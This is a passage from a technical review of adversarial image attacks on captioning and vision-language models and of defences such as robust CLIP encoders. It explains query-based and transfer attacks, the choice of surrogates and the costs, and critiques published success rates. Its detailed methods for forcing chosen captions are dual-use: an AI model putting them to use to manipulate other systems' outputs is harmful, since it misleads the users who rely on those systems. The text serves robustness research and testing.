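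3. Attack. The attacker keeps a population of 40 altered images and repeatedly combines them. If a new version's caption is at least as close to the target text as the old one's, it replaces the old version. CLIP's text encoder, running on the attacker's own machine, measures the closeness.

The last stage uses differential evolution, a search method that works without gradients. For the j-th image in the population, it proposes

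v = xⱼ + F(xₐ − x_b) + F(x_best − xⱼ)

where xₐ and x_b are two other images picked at random, x_best is the best image so far and F is 0.7. Suppose one pixel value is 100 in xⱼ, 104 in xₐ, 101 in x_b and 110 in x_best. The proposed value is 100 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 109.1. The new version takes each proposed value with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise keeps the old one.

Targeting the right region seems to help other attacks as well. *AICAttack* (2024) uses the captioning model's attention to choose pixels, and it did better with attention for the whole sentence than for separate words. The separate-word version could choose pixels in unimportant parts of the image because of words such as "a" and "in".

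Zeng and colleagues do not give a total number of queries, but the last stage took 46.5 rounds on average, with 40 queries per round, which we can estimate as about 1,860 queries per image. The number of rounds had a standard deviation of 37, so some images probably needed more than 3,000 queries. The Ask stage adds more. At one query per second, 1,860 queries would take 31 minutes, and a service could easily notice so many near-copies of one picture. Zeng and colleagues say that a provider could block the attack by limiting queries.

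The attack was much quicker on their own computer. It reached a CLIP text similarity of 0.951 in 151 seconds, while Lapid and Sipper's encoder-only attack reached 0.82 in 29 seconds.

The table gives METEOR scores against the target text. The budgets, 25 and 15, are average changes per pixel value. Even the smaller one is almost twice the maximum change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

| Attack | ViT-GPT2, 25 | ViT-GPT2, 15 | Show-Attend-and-Tell, 25 | Show-Attend-and-Tell, 15 |
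|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.382 | 0.361 |
| Encoder plus queries | 0.433 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.375 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | 0.696 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 0.617 |
| Without Attend | 0.541 | 0.461 | 0.642 | 0.438 |
| Without Ask | 0.398 | 0.378 | 0.364 | 0.341 |

The complete attack had no access to the encoder, but it came much closer to its targets than the encoder-only attack did. Adding queries to the encoder-only attack improved it only slightly.

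### Do encoder-only attacks lose the meaning?

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to semantic loss. Ask, Attend, Attack avoids this loss by comparing each caption directly with the target text instead of using a target image.

Semantic loss certainly occurs. For the target text "a man is looking at a cell phone in a mirror", the image generator drew the scene correctly, but the attack that combines the encoder with queries produced a caption that fitted the drawing without conveying the text. The encoder-only attack starts from the same kind of drawing. The budget results also fit the explanation that semantic loss limits the encoder-only attack. On ViT-GPT2, raising the average change from 15 to 25 improved Ask, Attend, Attack by 0.140 and the encoder-only attack by only 0.016, so something other than the budget was limiting the encoder-only attack. That could be semantic loss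 or the penalty that Lapid and Sipper's loss function places on large changes.

The results without the Ask stage suggest that semantic loss does not explain most of the gap. In that version, the target consisted of random words, but the search still compared captions directly with the target text. If semantic loss were the encoder-only attack's main disadvantage, the direct search should have kept its lead. For both models and both budgets, it instead scored lower than the encoder-only attack on three of the four measures. The exception was SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships in two captions.

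Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from choosing targets that the model can easily reach from the original image. Zeng and colleagues' examples support this. When they used words from outside the collected dictionary, the target "the helicopter is hovering in the sky" produced "a man is holding a knife in his hand". The dictionary for the theme "animal" had about 90 words at a budget of 25 and 51 at a budget of 10. An attacker who wants a tank to be captioned as an ambulance may find that the dictionary lacks the word "ambulance", whereas an attacker with the encoder can use any photograph of an ambulance as a target.

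A fair test of semantic loss would use the same target texts for both attacks, including difficult ones, and would score the encoder-only outputs against the model's own captions for the target images.

### What each level of access can force

The figures below come from different models, budgets and measures of success, so they indicate what attackers have achieved at each level of access but do not form a ranking.

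| Access | What the attacker can force | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Exact captions of a kind the model already writes; chosen keywords; badly wrong captions | About 18 to 30 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5-7B, by estimate; weaker if the prompt changes | Good for exact wording on older models: 95.8% for Show-and-Fool, 99.3% for Xu and colleagues. On BLIP, Parekh reports 94–96% for short phrases. The LLaVA results are untargeted. |
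| Encoder only | Badly wrong captions; a chosen meaning on some models; exact wording less often | About 6 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5-7B; no queries | Good for untargeted attacks: Mei and colleagues cut CIDEr from 115.5 to 7.1. Mixed for targeted ones: 2.0 to 41.2% on four newer models at ε = 0.05, by Zini and colleagues' judge. |
| Encoder plus queries | A meaning slightly closer to the target than with the encoder alone | 97 seconds in one example, plus queries | Weak: small gains in average scores on two small models, from Zeng and colleagues. |
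| Captions only | A meaning built from words that the search finds within reach of the image | Roughly 1,900 queries per image, plus those of the Ask stage; large pixel changes | Limited: high average scores on the same two models, but no success rate, and failures on harder targets. |

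## Attacks when the attacker has a different encoder

An attacker without the victim's encoder has to rely on transfer, making the image with a surrogate and hoping that it also misleads the captioning model. The simplest version often fails, as when Zeng and colleagues used CLIP's encoder to attack ViT-GPT2. Later attacks have made commercial models with secret encoders produce descriptions the attacker chose, but their best results use perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit of 8/255.

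### Why an altered image can still work

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for transfer. The altered image must change the features of the victim's encoder, and that change must then pass through the connector and decoder to the text. Every encoder-only attack must meet the second condition. When the attacker has a different encoder, the perturbation must also work on an encoder it wasn't made for.

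It may react because encoders trained on similar photographs come to depend on some of the same patterns. Consider again a simplified encoder in which a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights of equal size that are either positive or negative. The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel according to the surrogate's weights. If the victim's weights have the same sign for a share a of the pixels, the attack has

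2a − 1

of the effect it would have with the victim's own weights. At a = 0.5 the pushes cancel out. At a = 0.55 the effect is only a tenth of the maximum, but in a 224 × 224 image with one value per pixel that is still about 22 times the typical effect of random noise.

Combining several surrogates can raise the agreement with the victim. If three surrogates each match the victim on 60 percent of pixels and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote matches it on 64.8 percent, and the attack's effect rises from 20 to 30 percent of the maximum. Five surrogates raise it to 37 percent. Encoders from the same family probably share many mistakes, so a mix of families should help more than several versions of CLIP.

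Random cropping has a similar purpose. At each step the attacker crops part of the altered image, enlarges it and computes the gradient from that part. A pattern that misleads the surrogate at only one position and size is then no longer useful. The attack may also be more likely to work after a service resizes the image.

An image can match the target summary vector by exploiting a quirk of the surrogate encoder, but it is harder to match local features from separate regions and intermediate features from several layers through such quirks alone.

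### AttackVLM: the starting point

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues tested their 2023 surrogate attack, AttackVLM, on six open models with ε = 8/255 and 100 PGD steps. One version matched the adversarial image directly to the target text, and another matched it to an image Stable Diffusion generated from that text.

Another version used queries to improve the picture-matched image. It added random noise to the image, measured how much closer each noisy copy's caption came to the target text, and estimated a gradient from the results. With 100 queries at each of eight steps, this would take about 800 queries per image.

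The table gives the mean CLIP text similarity between the output and the target text:

| Victim | Clean | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
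| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Transfer alone raised LLaVA's score by only 0.012 and Img2Prompt's by 0.015, so nearly all the improvement on those two models came from the queries. The transfer attack made its biggest gains on BLIP and UniDiffuser, but these may not reflect transfer, because Zhao and colleagues used CLIP and BLIP as surrogates and UniDiffuser contains a CLIP encoder.

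The table also gives BLIP and BLIP-2 the same text-matching scores to three decimals with all five text encoders, which suggests a copying error. Its figures are average similarities, not success rates, although Zhao and colleagues write of a high success rate.

Similarity scores on the surrogates suggest why text matching transferred worse. On one CLIP encoder, a generated picture of the target scene had a similarity of 0.313 to the target text, an image-matched attack reached 0.302, and a text-matched attack reached 0.570. The text-matched score is so far above the generated picture's that it probably depends on quirks of that encoder, and Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting.

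### Crops and patches: M-Attack and FOA-Attack

M-Attack (2025) adds random resizing and cropping and uses several encoders at once. The title of its paper claims a success rate of over 90 percent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

FOA-Attack, from the same year, matches individual patches of the altered image with patches of the target. It pairs them by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. A patch showing an ambulance wheel in the lower left of the target could therefore guide changes to a patch elsewhere in the altered image.

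These attacks can leave visible marks. Mei and colleagues show a FOA-Attack image in which the outline of a fruit from the target appears on a green leaf, and an M-Attack image with word-like shapes in the sky. Over 500 images, M-Attack's changes averaged 15.3 in length (‖x′ − x‖), compared with 4.4 for their own VEAttack. Part of that gap comes from the larger budgets that transfer attacks use. A tester should look at the altered images before accepting that a person would miss the change.

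### SGHA-Attack and an independent run of M-Attack

In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested their method and M-Attack on three commercial models. SGHA-Attack uses an image generator to create a pool of images from the target text, then keeps the five that the surrogate scores as closest to the text. It moves the altered image's features towards those of all five, at the surrogate's final output and at several intermediate layers. It also matches the image's features to the text encoder's at the same depths.

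Using five pictures reduces the effect of a bad one on the attack. The method weights each picture in proportion to exp(s/5), where s is the picture's cosine similarity to the text. This is meant to favor the best pictures, but similarities of 0.35 and 0.25 give weights that differ by only 2 percent, so in practice the result is almost a plain average.

On the commercial models, Wang, Luo and colleagues added their method to M-Attack's procedure and used three CLIP encoders as surrogates. They tested 100 pairs of images and target texts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives targeted success in percent:

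| Attack | ε | Steps | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, image matching | 8/255 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M-Attack | 8/255 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SGHA-Attack | 8/255 | 100 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| AttackVLM, image matching | 16/255 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M-Attack | 16/255 | 300 | 47 | 45 | 7 |
| SGHA-Attack | 16/255 | 300 | 79 | 67 | 26 |

M-Attack succeeded on 47 percent of pairs against GPT-4o, about half the rate claimed in its title. It came closer on the untargeted measure, succeeding on 87 percent of images at the larger budget. With 100 pairs, the 95 percent interval around 47 percent is about 38 to 57, so chance does not explain the shortfall, but the papers may define success differently.

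Plain image matching never succeeded, even with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The paper does not make clear whether plain matching used the same three surrogates as M-Attack. If it did, cropping would account for much of M-Attack's advantage.

The rise from 4 to 47 percent cannot be attributed to the budget alone, because the number of steps also tripled. An attacker using M-Attack with a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps rarely made these models produce a chosen description.

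The developers of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 have since released several newer generations of models, so these rates are more useful for comparing transfer attacks than for estimating how vulnerable current models are.

### Current commercial models and a learned starting point

The most recent evidence comes from Shahgir and colleagues, whose tests include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all current in late 2026. They start from PRAFAttack, which extends FOA-Attack's patch matching to intermediate layers. Like other gradient attacks, PRAFAttack begins with random noise and needs hundreds of steps per image.

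Their addition, SPARK, is a small network that learns to supply a better starting perturbation. It receives the source image, the target image's features from three surrogates and the current perturbation, and proposes an update. In each round

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + G(source, target features, tanh(hₖ), k)

δₖ₊₁ = ε · tanh(hₖ₊₁)

where G is the network, h is its running result and δ is the perturbation. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, δ stays within the budget. After training on 50,400 image pairs, the network needs four rounds for a new pair and no gradients through the surrogates. An ordinary attack then continues from its output.

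The table gives success rates in percent for PRAFAttack with five surrogates. Each test set has 1,000 pairs, and the standard budget in the study is 16/255:

| Photographs | Start | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, categories used in training | random | 31.9 | 69.1 | 45.5 |
| | SPARK | 36.8 | 72.1 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet, other categories | random | 30.4 | 64.7 | 41.6 |
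| | SPARK | 37.6 | 70.0 | 47.0 |
| ObjectNet | random | 16.4 | 45.9 | 28.3 |
| | SPARK | 17.3 | 49.6 | 36.1 |

Current commercial models are therefore still vulnerable to targeted transfer attacks at this budget, even without any trial queries. However, Shahgir and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and otherwise set it low, so a service that uses more reasoning might respond differently. They also report no results for these three models at 8/255, where PRAFAttack did much worse on the study's six open models.

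Claude Opus 5.5 was the easiest of the three models to attack, whereas Claude 3.5 had been the hardest in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests. The attacks and scoring differed, so this does not prove that Claude became easier to attack, but a good result for one version gives little assurance about the next.

The learned start added 3.0 to 5.2 percentage points on ImageNet categories from its training. Adding surrogates seems to help more. On the six open models, PRAFAttack with a random start averaged 61.6 percent with three surrogates and 72.6 percent with five. One of the five was the encoder of InternVL3-1B, which is related to one of the victims, InternVL3.5-8B. That victim's rate rose by 13.8 points, but the others' rates also rose by 8.7 to 11.5 points, so the related encoder explains little of the average gain.

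SPARK's main benefit is speed. With three surrogates, 50 steps from a starting perturbation generated by its network succeeded 63.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than 300 steps from a random start. The network alone succeeded 53.4 percent of the time with about 1/150 of the computation, but it generalised poorly, falling to 40.8 percent on new ImageNet categories and 19.9 percent on ObjectNet. It also has to be trained for the intended perturbation budget. Shrinking perturbations made for 16/255 to fit 8/255 gave a success rate of at most 5.3 percent, while a network trained at 8/255 reached 22.1 percent.

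Shahgir and colleagues gave each of the four rounds its own network instead of sharing one. The larger model fitted the surrogates better, even on validation images, but its success rate on the victim models fell from 53.4 to 50.8 percent. A closer fit to the surrogates therefore does not reliably indicate a stronger attack.

In the other experiment, they trained the network with MPCAttack's loss instead of PRAFAttack's, which uses local and intermediate features. Success fell to 41.6 percent. This suggests that matching those features helps, although the two losses also differ in other ways.

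### Grounding-Driven Attack: choosing where to change the image

Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute poor transfer partly to encoders relying on different regions of an image. They compared the top 20 percent of patches in different models' attention maps, dividing the number of patches shared by both maps by the number that appear in either. LLaVA-1.5 and a CLIP encoder of the same type as its own scored 0.112. Two random selections would score about 0.04/0.36 = 0.111, so the maps overlapped no more than expected by chance.

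Maps from Grad-ECLIP, a method that finds the image regions most relevant to a text, reached 0.223 with LLaVA. Hiding those regions also removed more of the caption's main words than hiding random regions. Grounding-Driven Attack therefore uses GPT-4o to caption the original image, finds the regions that match the caption, and concentrates an untargeted attack on them.

The argument from attention maps is incomplete because disagreement between the maps does not by itself stop an attack. Mei and colleagues showed that adversarial images made on LLaVA-1.5's own CLIP encoder spoil its captions almost completely, even though the two attention maps barely overlap. Disagreement might still matter when the encoders differ, but that needs a separate test.

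The method also defines its budget differently. For a pixel with importance M, the allowance is

r · ε + (M / ΣM) · (1 − r) · ε · N

where N is the number of pixels, ΣM is the total importance and r is the share of the budget spread evenly. Here ε is the average allowance, not the maximum. Suppose ε = 8/255, r = 0.5 and the important region covers a fifth of the image evenly. The background may change by 4/255, but the important region may change by 4/255 + 20/255 = 24/255.

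Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that their attack transfers better to open and commercial models than earlier encoder-based attacks do. A comparison could show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right regions only if the rival attack had the same total perturbation budget and the same freedom to concentrate it in particular regions.

### Robust encoders make better surrogates

Mei and colleagues tried a different kind of surrogate. FARE and TeCoA are robust versions of the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, trained on adversarial images so that their features change less under attack. Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack on one encoder and gave the images to captioning models with another. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, where lower means more damage:

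| Captioning model | Its encoder | ε | Clean | Images made on CLIP | Images made on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 8/255 | 115.5 | same encoder | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FARE | 8/255 | 102.4 | 100.4 | same encoder |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TeCoA | 8/255 | 88.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | CLIP | 8/255 | 79.7 | same encoder | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | FARE | 8/255 | 74.1 | 78.1 | same encoder |
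| OpenFlamingo-9B | TeCoA | 8/255 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 16/255 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | its own | 16/255 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | a larger CLIP | 16/255 | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made using standard CLIP had no measurable effect on models with the robust encoders. Three of the four scores rose by about 4 points, probably because the scores under attack again come from only 500 images. The fourth fell from 102.4 to 100.4, a smaller change than those rises.

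In the other direction, images made on FARE cut the scores of both models with standard CLIP by about two thirds, although the paper's text gives 58.5 percent, which does not match its table. Images made on TeCoA lowered the scores further, to 22.1 for LLaVA and 17.7 for OpenFlamingo. The attack is still stronger when the attacker has the right encoder, since images made on standard CLIP cut LLaVA's score to 3.7.

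The lower rows allow twice the pixel change, so the 8.9 for MiniGPT-4 does not mean that it is easier to attack than LLaVA. Within each row, where the two sources can be compared, FARE was the better surrogate for all three models. However, the captions from mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL kept about two thirds to three quarters of their score.

According to Mei and colleagues, a robust encoder ignores fine, fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to make changes that alter what many encoders detect. An attack on standard CLIP can succeed with patterns that affect only CLIP. As evidence, they show heat maps of how far the patch tokens moved. Adversarial images made to attack CLIP barely moved the tokens of FARE, a robust encoder, whereas images made to attack FARE moved CLIP's tokens the most of all the combinations shown.

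The heat maps support only part of this. LLaVA with standard CLIP scored 38.7 on images made on FARE and 3.7 on images made on CLIP, so the FARE images hurt it much less. If only the size of the movement mattered, they would have hurt it more. The direction must matter too, and the heat maps do not show it.

A separate test supports the practical finding. When the ALBEF model had to find the text that matched an image, switching the surrogate from CLIP to FARE raised VEAttack's success rate from 16.6 to 35.4 percent. All the robust surrogates here descend from CLIP, so an attack on a robust encoder from another family would be a useful check.

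Not every strong encoder is a good surrogate. At 16/255, adversarial images made using the encoder of mPLUG-Owl2 or Qwen-VL ruined that model's own captions but left those of the other models almost unchanged. Mei and colleagues suggest that these encoders have specialised features, and point to a plot in which each encoder's features form a separate cluster. The plot is weak evidence because the same position in the feature vectors of two separately trained encoders may not mean the same thing, so their features could form separate clusters even if both encoders relied on the same patterns in the image.

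A tester who assumes that the attacker lacks the encoder should include at least one robust encoder among the surrogates. Adding one requires no change to the attack, and omitting it could make a system look much safer than it is.

### Why published success rates disagree

The InstructTA paper by Wang, Ma and colleagues reports that M-Attack succeeded on 17 of 1,000 images (1.7 percent) against BLIP-2 at ε = 8/255. Wang, Luo and colleagues report 9.9 percent for the same attack, victim and budget. With samples of 1,000, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

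Wang, Luo and colleagues used short COCO captions as targets, which probably explains some of the gap, and the two GPT-4 judges may have had different instructions. The cause is unlikely to be specific to M-Attack, because plain image matching shows a similar gap on BLIP-2, scoring 41.4 percent in the InstructTA paper and 82.8 percent in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests.

The choice of target also affects the results of the commercial tests. Semantic loss counts against the attack when Wang, Luo and colleagues compare the output with the attacker's text, but not when Shahgir and colleagues compare it with the victim's own caption of the target image. The average success rate with SPARK also depended on the photographs. It was 53.2 percent on familiar ImageNet categories and 34.3 percent on ObjectNet, with the same attack, judge and commercial models.

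A difference in surrogates could also explain why M-Attack did far worse than plain image matching on BLIP-2 (9.9 against 82.8 percent) but far better on the commercial models. If the BLIP-2 tests used the victim's own encoder as the surrogate, M-Attack's cropping would have weakened the fit to that encoder, and better transfer would have brought no benefit.

Other evidence also suggests that SGHA-Attack may have been tested with a known encoder. Image matching gave BLIP-2 a mean CLIP score of 0.758 in these tests, compared with 0.543 in Zhao and colleagues' original experiment at the same budget. Wang, Luo and colleagues also mention settings for surrogates of the same sizes as the encoders in LLaVA and BLIP-2. A tester should therefore not use SGHA-Attack's targeted success rates of 94.7 percent on BLIP-2 and 96.4 percent on LLaVA to estimate the risk from an attacker who has to guess the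 encoder.

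## Defending a captioning system and judging its exposure

Researchers designed the robust encoders TeCoA and FARE as defences, although they also make effective surrogates. A developer can replace standard CLIP with either one so that small pixel changes change the features less. Ye and colleagues class this as a training-phase defence. They list three other kinds that work while the model is in use: cleaning the input, adjusting the model's internal computation and checking the output.

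### Training an encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. PGD alters the training images to raise a loss as far as the budget allows, and the developer then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower that loss on the altered images. TeCoA and FARE differ in the loss they use.

TeCoA, from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), needs labelled images. CLIP's text encoder turns every label into a vector, and the loss is low when the image matches its correct label y better than the others:

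L_TeCoA(x) = −log( exp(c_y / τ) / Σ exp(c_k / τ) ), with c_k = cos( s(x), T(t_k) )

Here s(x) is the image's summary vector, T(t_k) is the vector of the k-th label and τ is the temperature, a small number. Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "cat" and τ is 0.01. A clean photograph of a dog with a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat" gets a probability of 99.3 percent for "dog" and a loss of 0.007. If PGD changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.27, the probability falls to 4.7 percent and the loss rises to 3.05. The next weight update makes the altered photograph match "dog" better.

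*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) omits τ from this loss. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the formula as printed would give even a perfect match a probability of at most 0.7 percent, so anyone reimplementing TeCoA should look up the scaling in the code.

They also propose FARE, which needs no labels. Its loss is

L_FARE(x) = max ‖s(x′) − s₀(x)‖², over every x′ within the budget

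where s₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and s is the encoder in training. If the loss reached zero, clean and attacked images would both have exactly the features that the original encoder gives the clean image. The connector and the language decoder could then stay as they were.

TeCoA gives no such assurance. Its loss constrains only similarities to ImageNet's labels, so features that matter for other content can drift. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so doubling every feature would leave the loss unchanged but double the inputs to LLaVA's connector.

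Schlarmann and colleagues prove that FARE limits the damage to CLIP's matching of images and texts. If the new features of an image differ from the original ones by a distance d, and the original features have length r, the image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/r. For r = 10 and d = 0.5, the limit is 0.1. This limit is loose, since clean images and their captions often have a similarity of only about 0.3.

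The proof concerns the summary vector, but LLaVA's decoder receives patch tokens. Mei and colleagues describe the attack used in FARE's training as an attack on the class token. When they tried it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard CLIP, the COCO caption score fell to 25.2, compared with 7.1 under their own attack on the patch tokens. FARE therefore trains against an attack that is not the most harmful to captions, and it protects the patch tokens only as a side effect. Applying the same loss to the patch tokens might protect captions better.

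Schlarmann and colleagues trained with two passes through ImageNet and ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train CLIP. They retrained TeCoA in the same way. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) points out that the original TeCoA used only two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, so an encoder listed only as "TeCoA" in a test report could be a much weaker one.

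### Benefit and price

Mei and colleagues attacked captioning models with encoders trained at 4/255, using a budget of 8/255. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO. The last column takes the lowest score from three sets of altered images, made on standard CLIP, TeCoA and FARE:

| Captioning model | Encoder | Clean | Attacked through its own encoder | Lowest of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
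| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TeCoA | 88.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FARE | 102.4 | 48.6 | 25.1 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | CLIP | 79.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | TeCoA | 66.9 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | FARE | 74.1 | 36.4 | 22.6 |

Under direct attack, LLaVA with FARE kept almost half of its clean score, while LLaVA with standard CLIP kept 3 percent. The paper's text reports that the average score under attack rose by 42.9 with FARE and 39.3 with TeCoA, but the table shows gains of 38.9 and 19.4. TeCoA was therefore much less effective in this test than the text suggests.

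The price is worse output on ordinary images. Schlarmann and colleagues measured it on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Clean images | Measure | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | CIDEr | 115.5 | 102.4 | 88.3 |
| Flickr30k captions | CIDEr | 77.5 | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| VQAv2, general questions | accuracy | 74.5 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| TextVQA, text in images | accuracy | 37.1 | 27.6 | 20.7 |
| POPE, whether an object is present | F1 | 84.5 | 76.3 | 72.2 |

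The loss is largest for reading text in images, where the model loses about a quarter of its accuracy with FARE and more than two fifths with TeCoA. The lower POPE scores mean that the model makes more mistakes about which objects are present, even without an attack.

Using a smaller perturbation budget in training reduces both the loss in performance on clean images and the protection against attacks. FARE trained at 2/255 scored 109.9 on clean COCO images but only 31.0 under a full-access attack at 4/255, compared with 40.9 for the version trained at 4/255.

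### Why a defence has to face several attacks

Attacking FARE directly made it look twice as robust as it was. Adversarial images made using TeCoA lowered the FARE system's score from 102.4 to 25.1, although the attack never used FARE's weights. TeCoA scores 25.3 under direct attack, so FARE's apparent lead under attack disappears. FARE is still the better choice because it captions clean images better.

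This result should not occur if the direct attack works as intended, because an attacker with FARE's weights can produce any image within the budget, including the ones made on TeCoA. Either PGD stopped at a poor solution, or it found images that change FARE's features a lot but harm the caption less. A tester can tell which happened by measuring how far each set of images moves FARE's patch tokens. If the TeCoA images move them further, the direct attack needs more steps or more random starts, and if they move them less, it needs a different loss.

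In an earlier transfer test, Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA with FARE adversarial images made on models with standard CLIP. It scored 105.3 and 108.8, no worse than on clean images, and they concluded that transfer attacks no longer succeed against robust encoders. That conclusion holds for images made on standard CLIP, but the later result shows that it does not hold for images made on another robust encoder.

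The number of steps also affects how often an attack succeeds. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write six exact texts, including a web address and "Sell your stocks", on 25 images each. Their full-access attack ran for 10,000 steps, and they report that it was much less successful with 500. The 10,000-step attack succeeded all 150 times with standard CLIP, even at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded five times with TeCoA trained at 2/255, three times with FARE trained at 2/255, and never with either encoder trained at 4/255.

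The Robust CLIP paper claims that such hidden attacks are "no longer possible" with FARE, but its test does not establish this. None of the 150 attempts succeeded, which at the usual 95 percent confidence level is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent. The test also counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's exact wording appeared. With TeCoA, another defence, LLaVA described one altered picture of a yellow train as a yellow bus at a gas station. The test counts that as a failed attack, even though the description is wrong.

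A tester should also run attacks designed for the particular defence, because an attacker who knows about a defence will take it into account. With a robust encoder, this means:

- attacking the encoder directly, with many steps, several random starts and more than one loss;
- adding images made on other robust encoders;
- running a full-access attack, which shows how much the encoder-only attacks miss;
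- counting an image as broken if any of these attacks breaks it.

Counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it can change the result considerably. If two attacks each break 50 of 100 images, with 25 in common, each has a success rate of 50 percent, but an attacker who can use either one breaks 75.

### Larger robust encoders and newer training methods

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, argue that two passes through ImageNet are too few for strong robustness. They use large encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images from the start, first on web-scale data and then on ImageNet, and they train LLaVA to work with them. The table gives scores under a full-access attack:

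| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4 |
| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 | 43.9 | 25.1 |
| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3 |

The larger of the two new encoders more than doubled FARE's score at both budgets but lost a further 7 points on clean captions. Accuracy again fell most on reading text, where it was 45 percent below standard CLIP's. FARE's score of 18.0 is lower than either of its scores in Mei and colleagues' tests, which suggests that even the TeCoA images do not show the worst case. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies' clean scores differ.

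FARE and Robust-LLaVA differ in the encoder's size, the amount of adversarial training and whether LLaVA trained with the new encoder. Size alone probably explains little of their difference in robustness, because moving from ViT-H to the larger ViT-G added only about 3 points under attack.

Malik and colleagues offer some evidence that the scale of training matters. They used a single learned matrix to convert each robust encoder's features into CLIP's, then attacked the converted encoders at 1/255 on image classification. Medium-sized encoders trained only on ImageNet fell below 60 percent accuracy on every dataset, while the large ones kept their robustness.

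Methods published in 2026 mostly refine the fine-tuning of CLIP:

- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes on images and captions from the web, as in CLIP's original training, instead of on ImageNet labels.
- *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests its method, DAFT, on LLaVA. Under attack at 8/255, its average CIDEr score was 8.0 above TeCoA's and 1.8 above FARE's.
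- *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses CLIP's text encoder to decide, for each image, how to limit the drift of the features from their original values.

DAFT's lead over FARE is small compared with the 23.5-point drop in FARE's score when Mei and colleagues changed the source of the images. Another attack could easily reverse the ranking of two encoders this close.

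### Fine-tuning the encoder or keeping it secret

A private language decoder gives little protection if the encoder is public. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 have different decoders and connectors but the same CLIP encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues used full access to OpenFlamingo to make adversarial images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and these images lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5. Images made on LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

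If a company fine-tunes its encoder privately, the attacker's copy no longer matches it. TeCoA and FARE, both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, show how much this can help, since adversarial images made on the original CLIP barely affect them. But an attacker can download TeCoA and FARE as well. A company that trained its own robust version of CLIP and kept the weights secret would be in the same position as the FARE system attacked with TeCoA images, which lost three quarters of its score.

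Ordinary fine-tuning, without attacked images, is harder to assess. The early experiments on classifiers suggest that retraining every layer stops most targeted attacks, but many untargeted ones still work. Schlarmann and colleagues also cite a 2022 method by Ban and Dong for making perturbations on a pre-trained model that still work on its fine-tuned versions. A developer can measure the effect of fine-tuning by making attacked images with the public encoder and testing them on the fine-tuned system.

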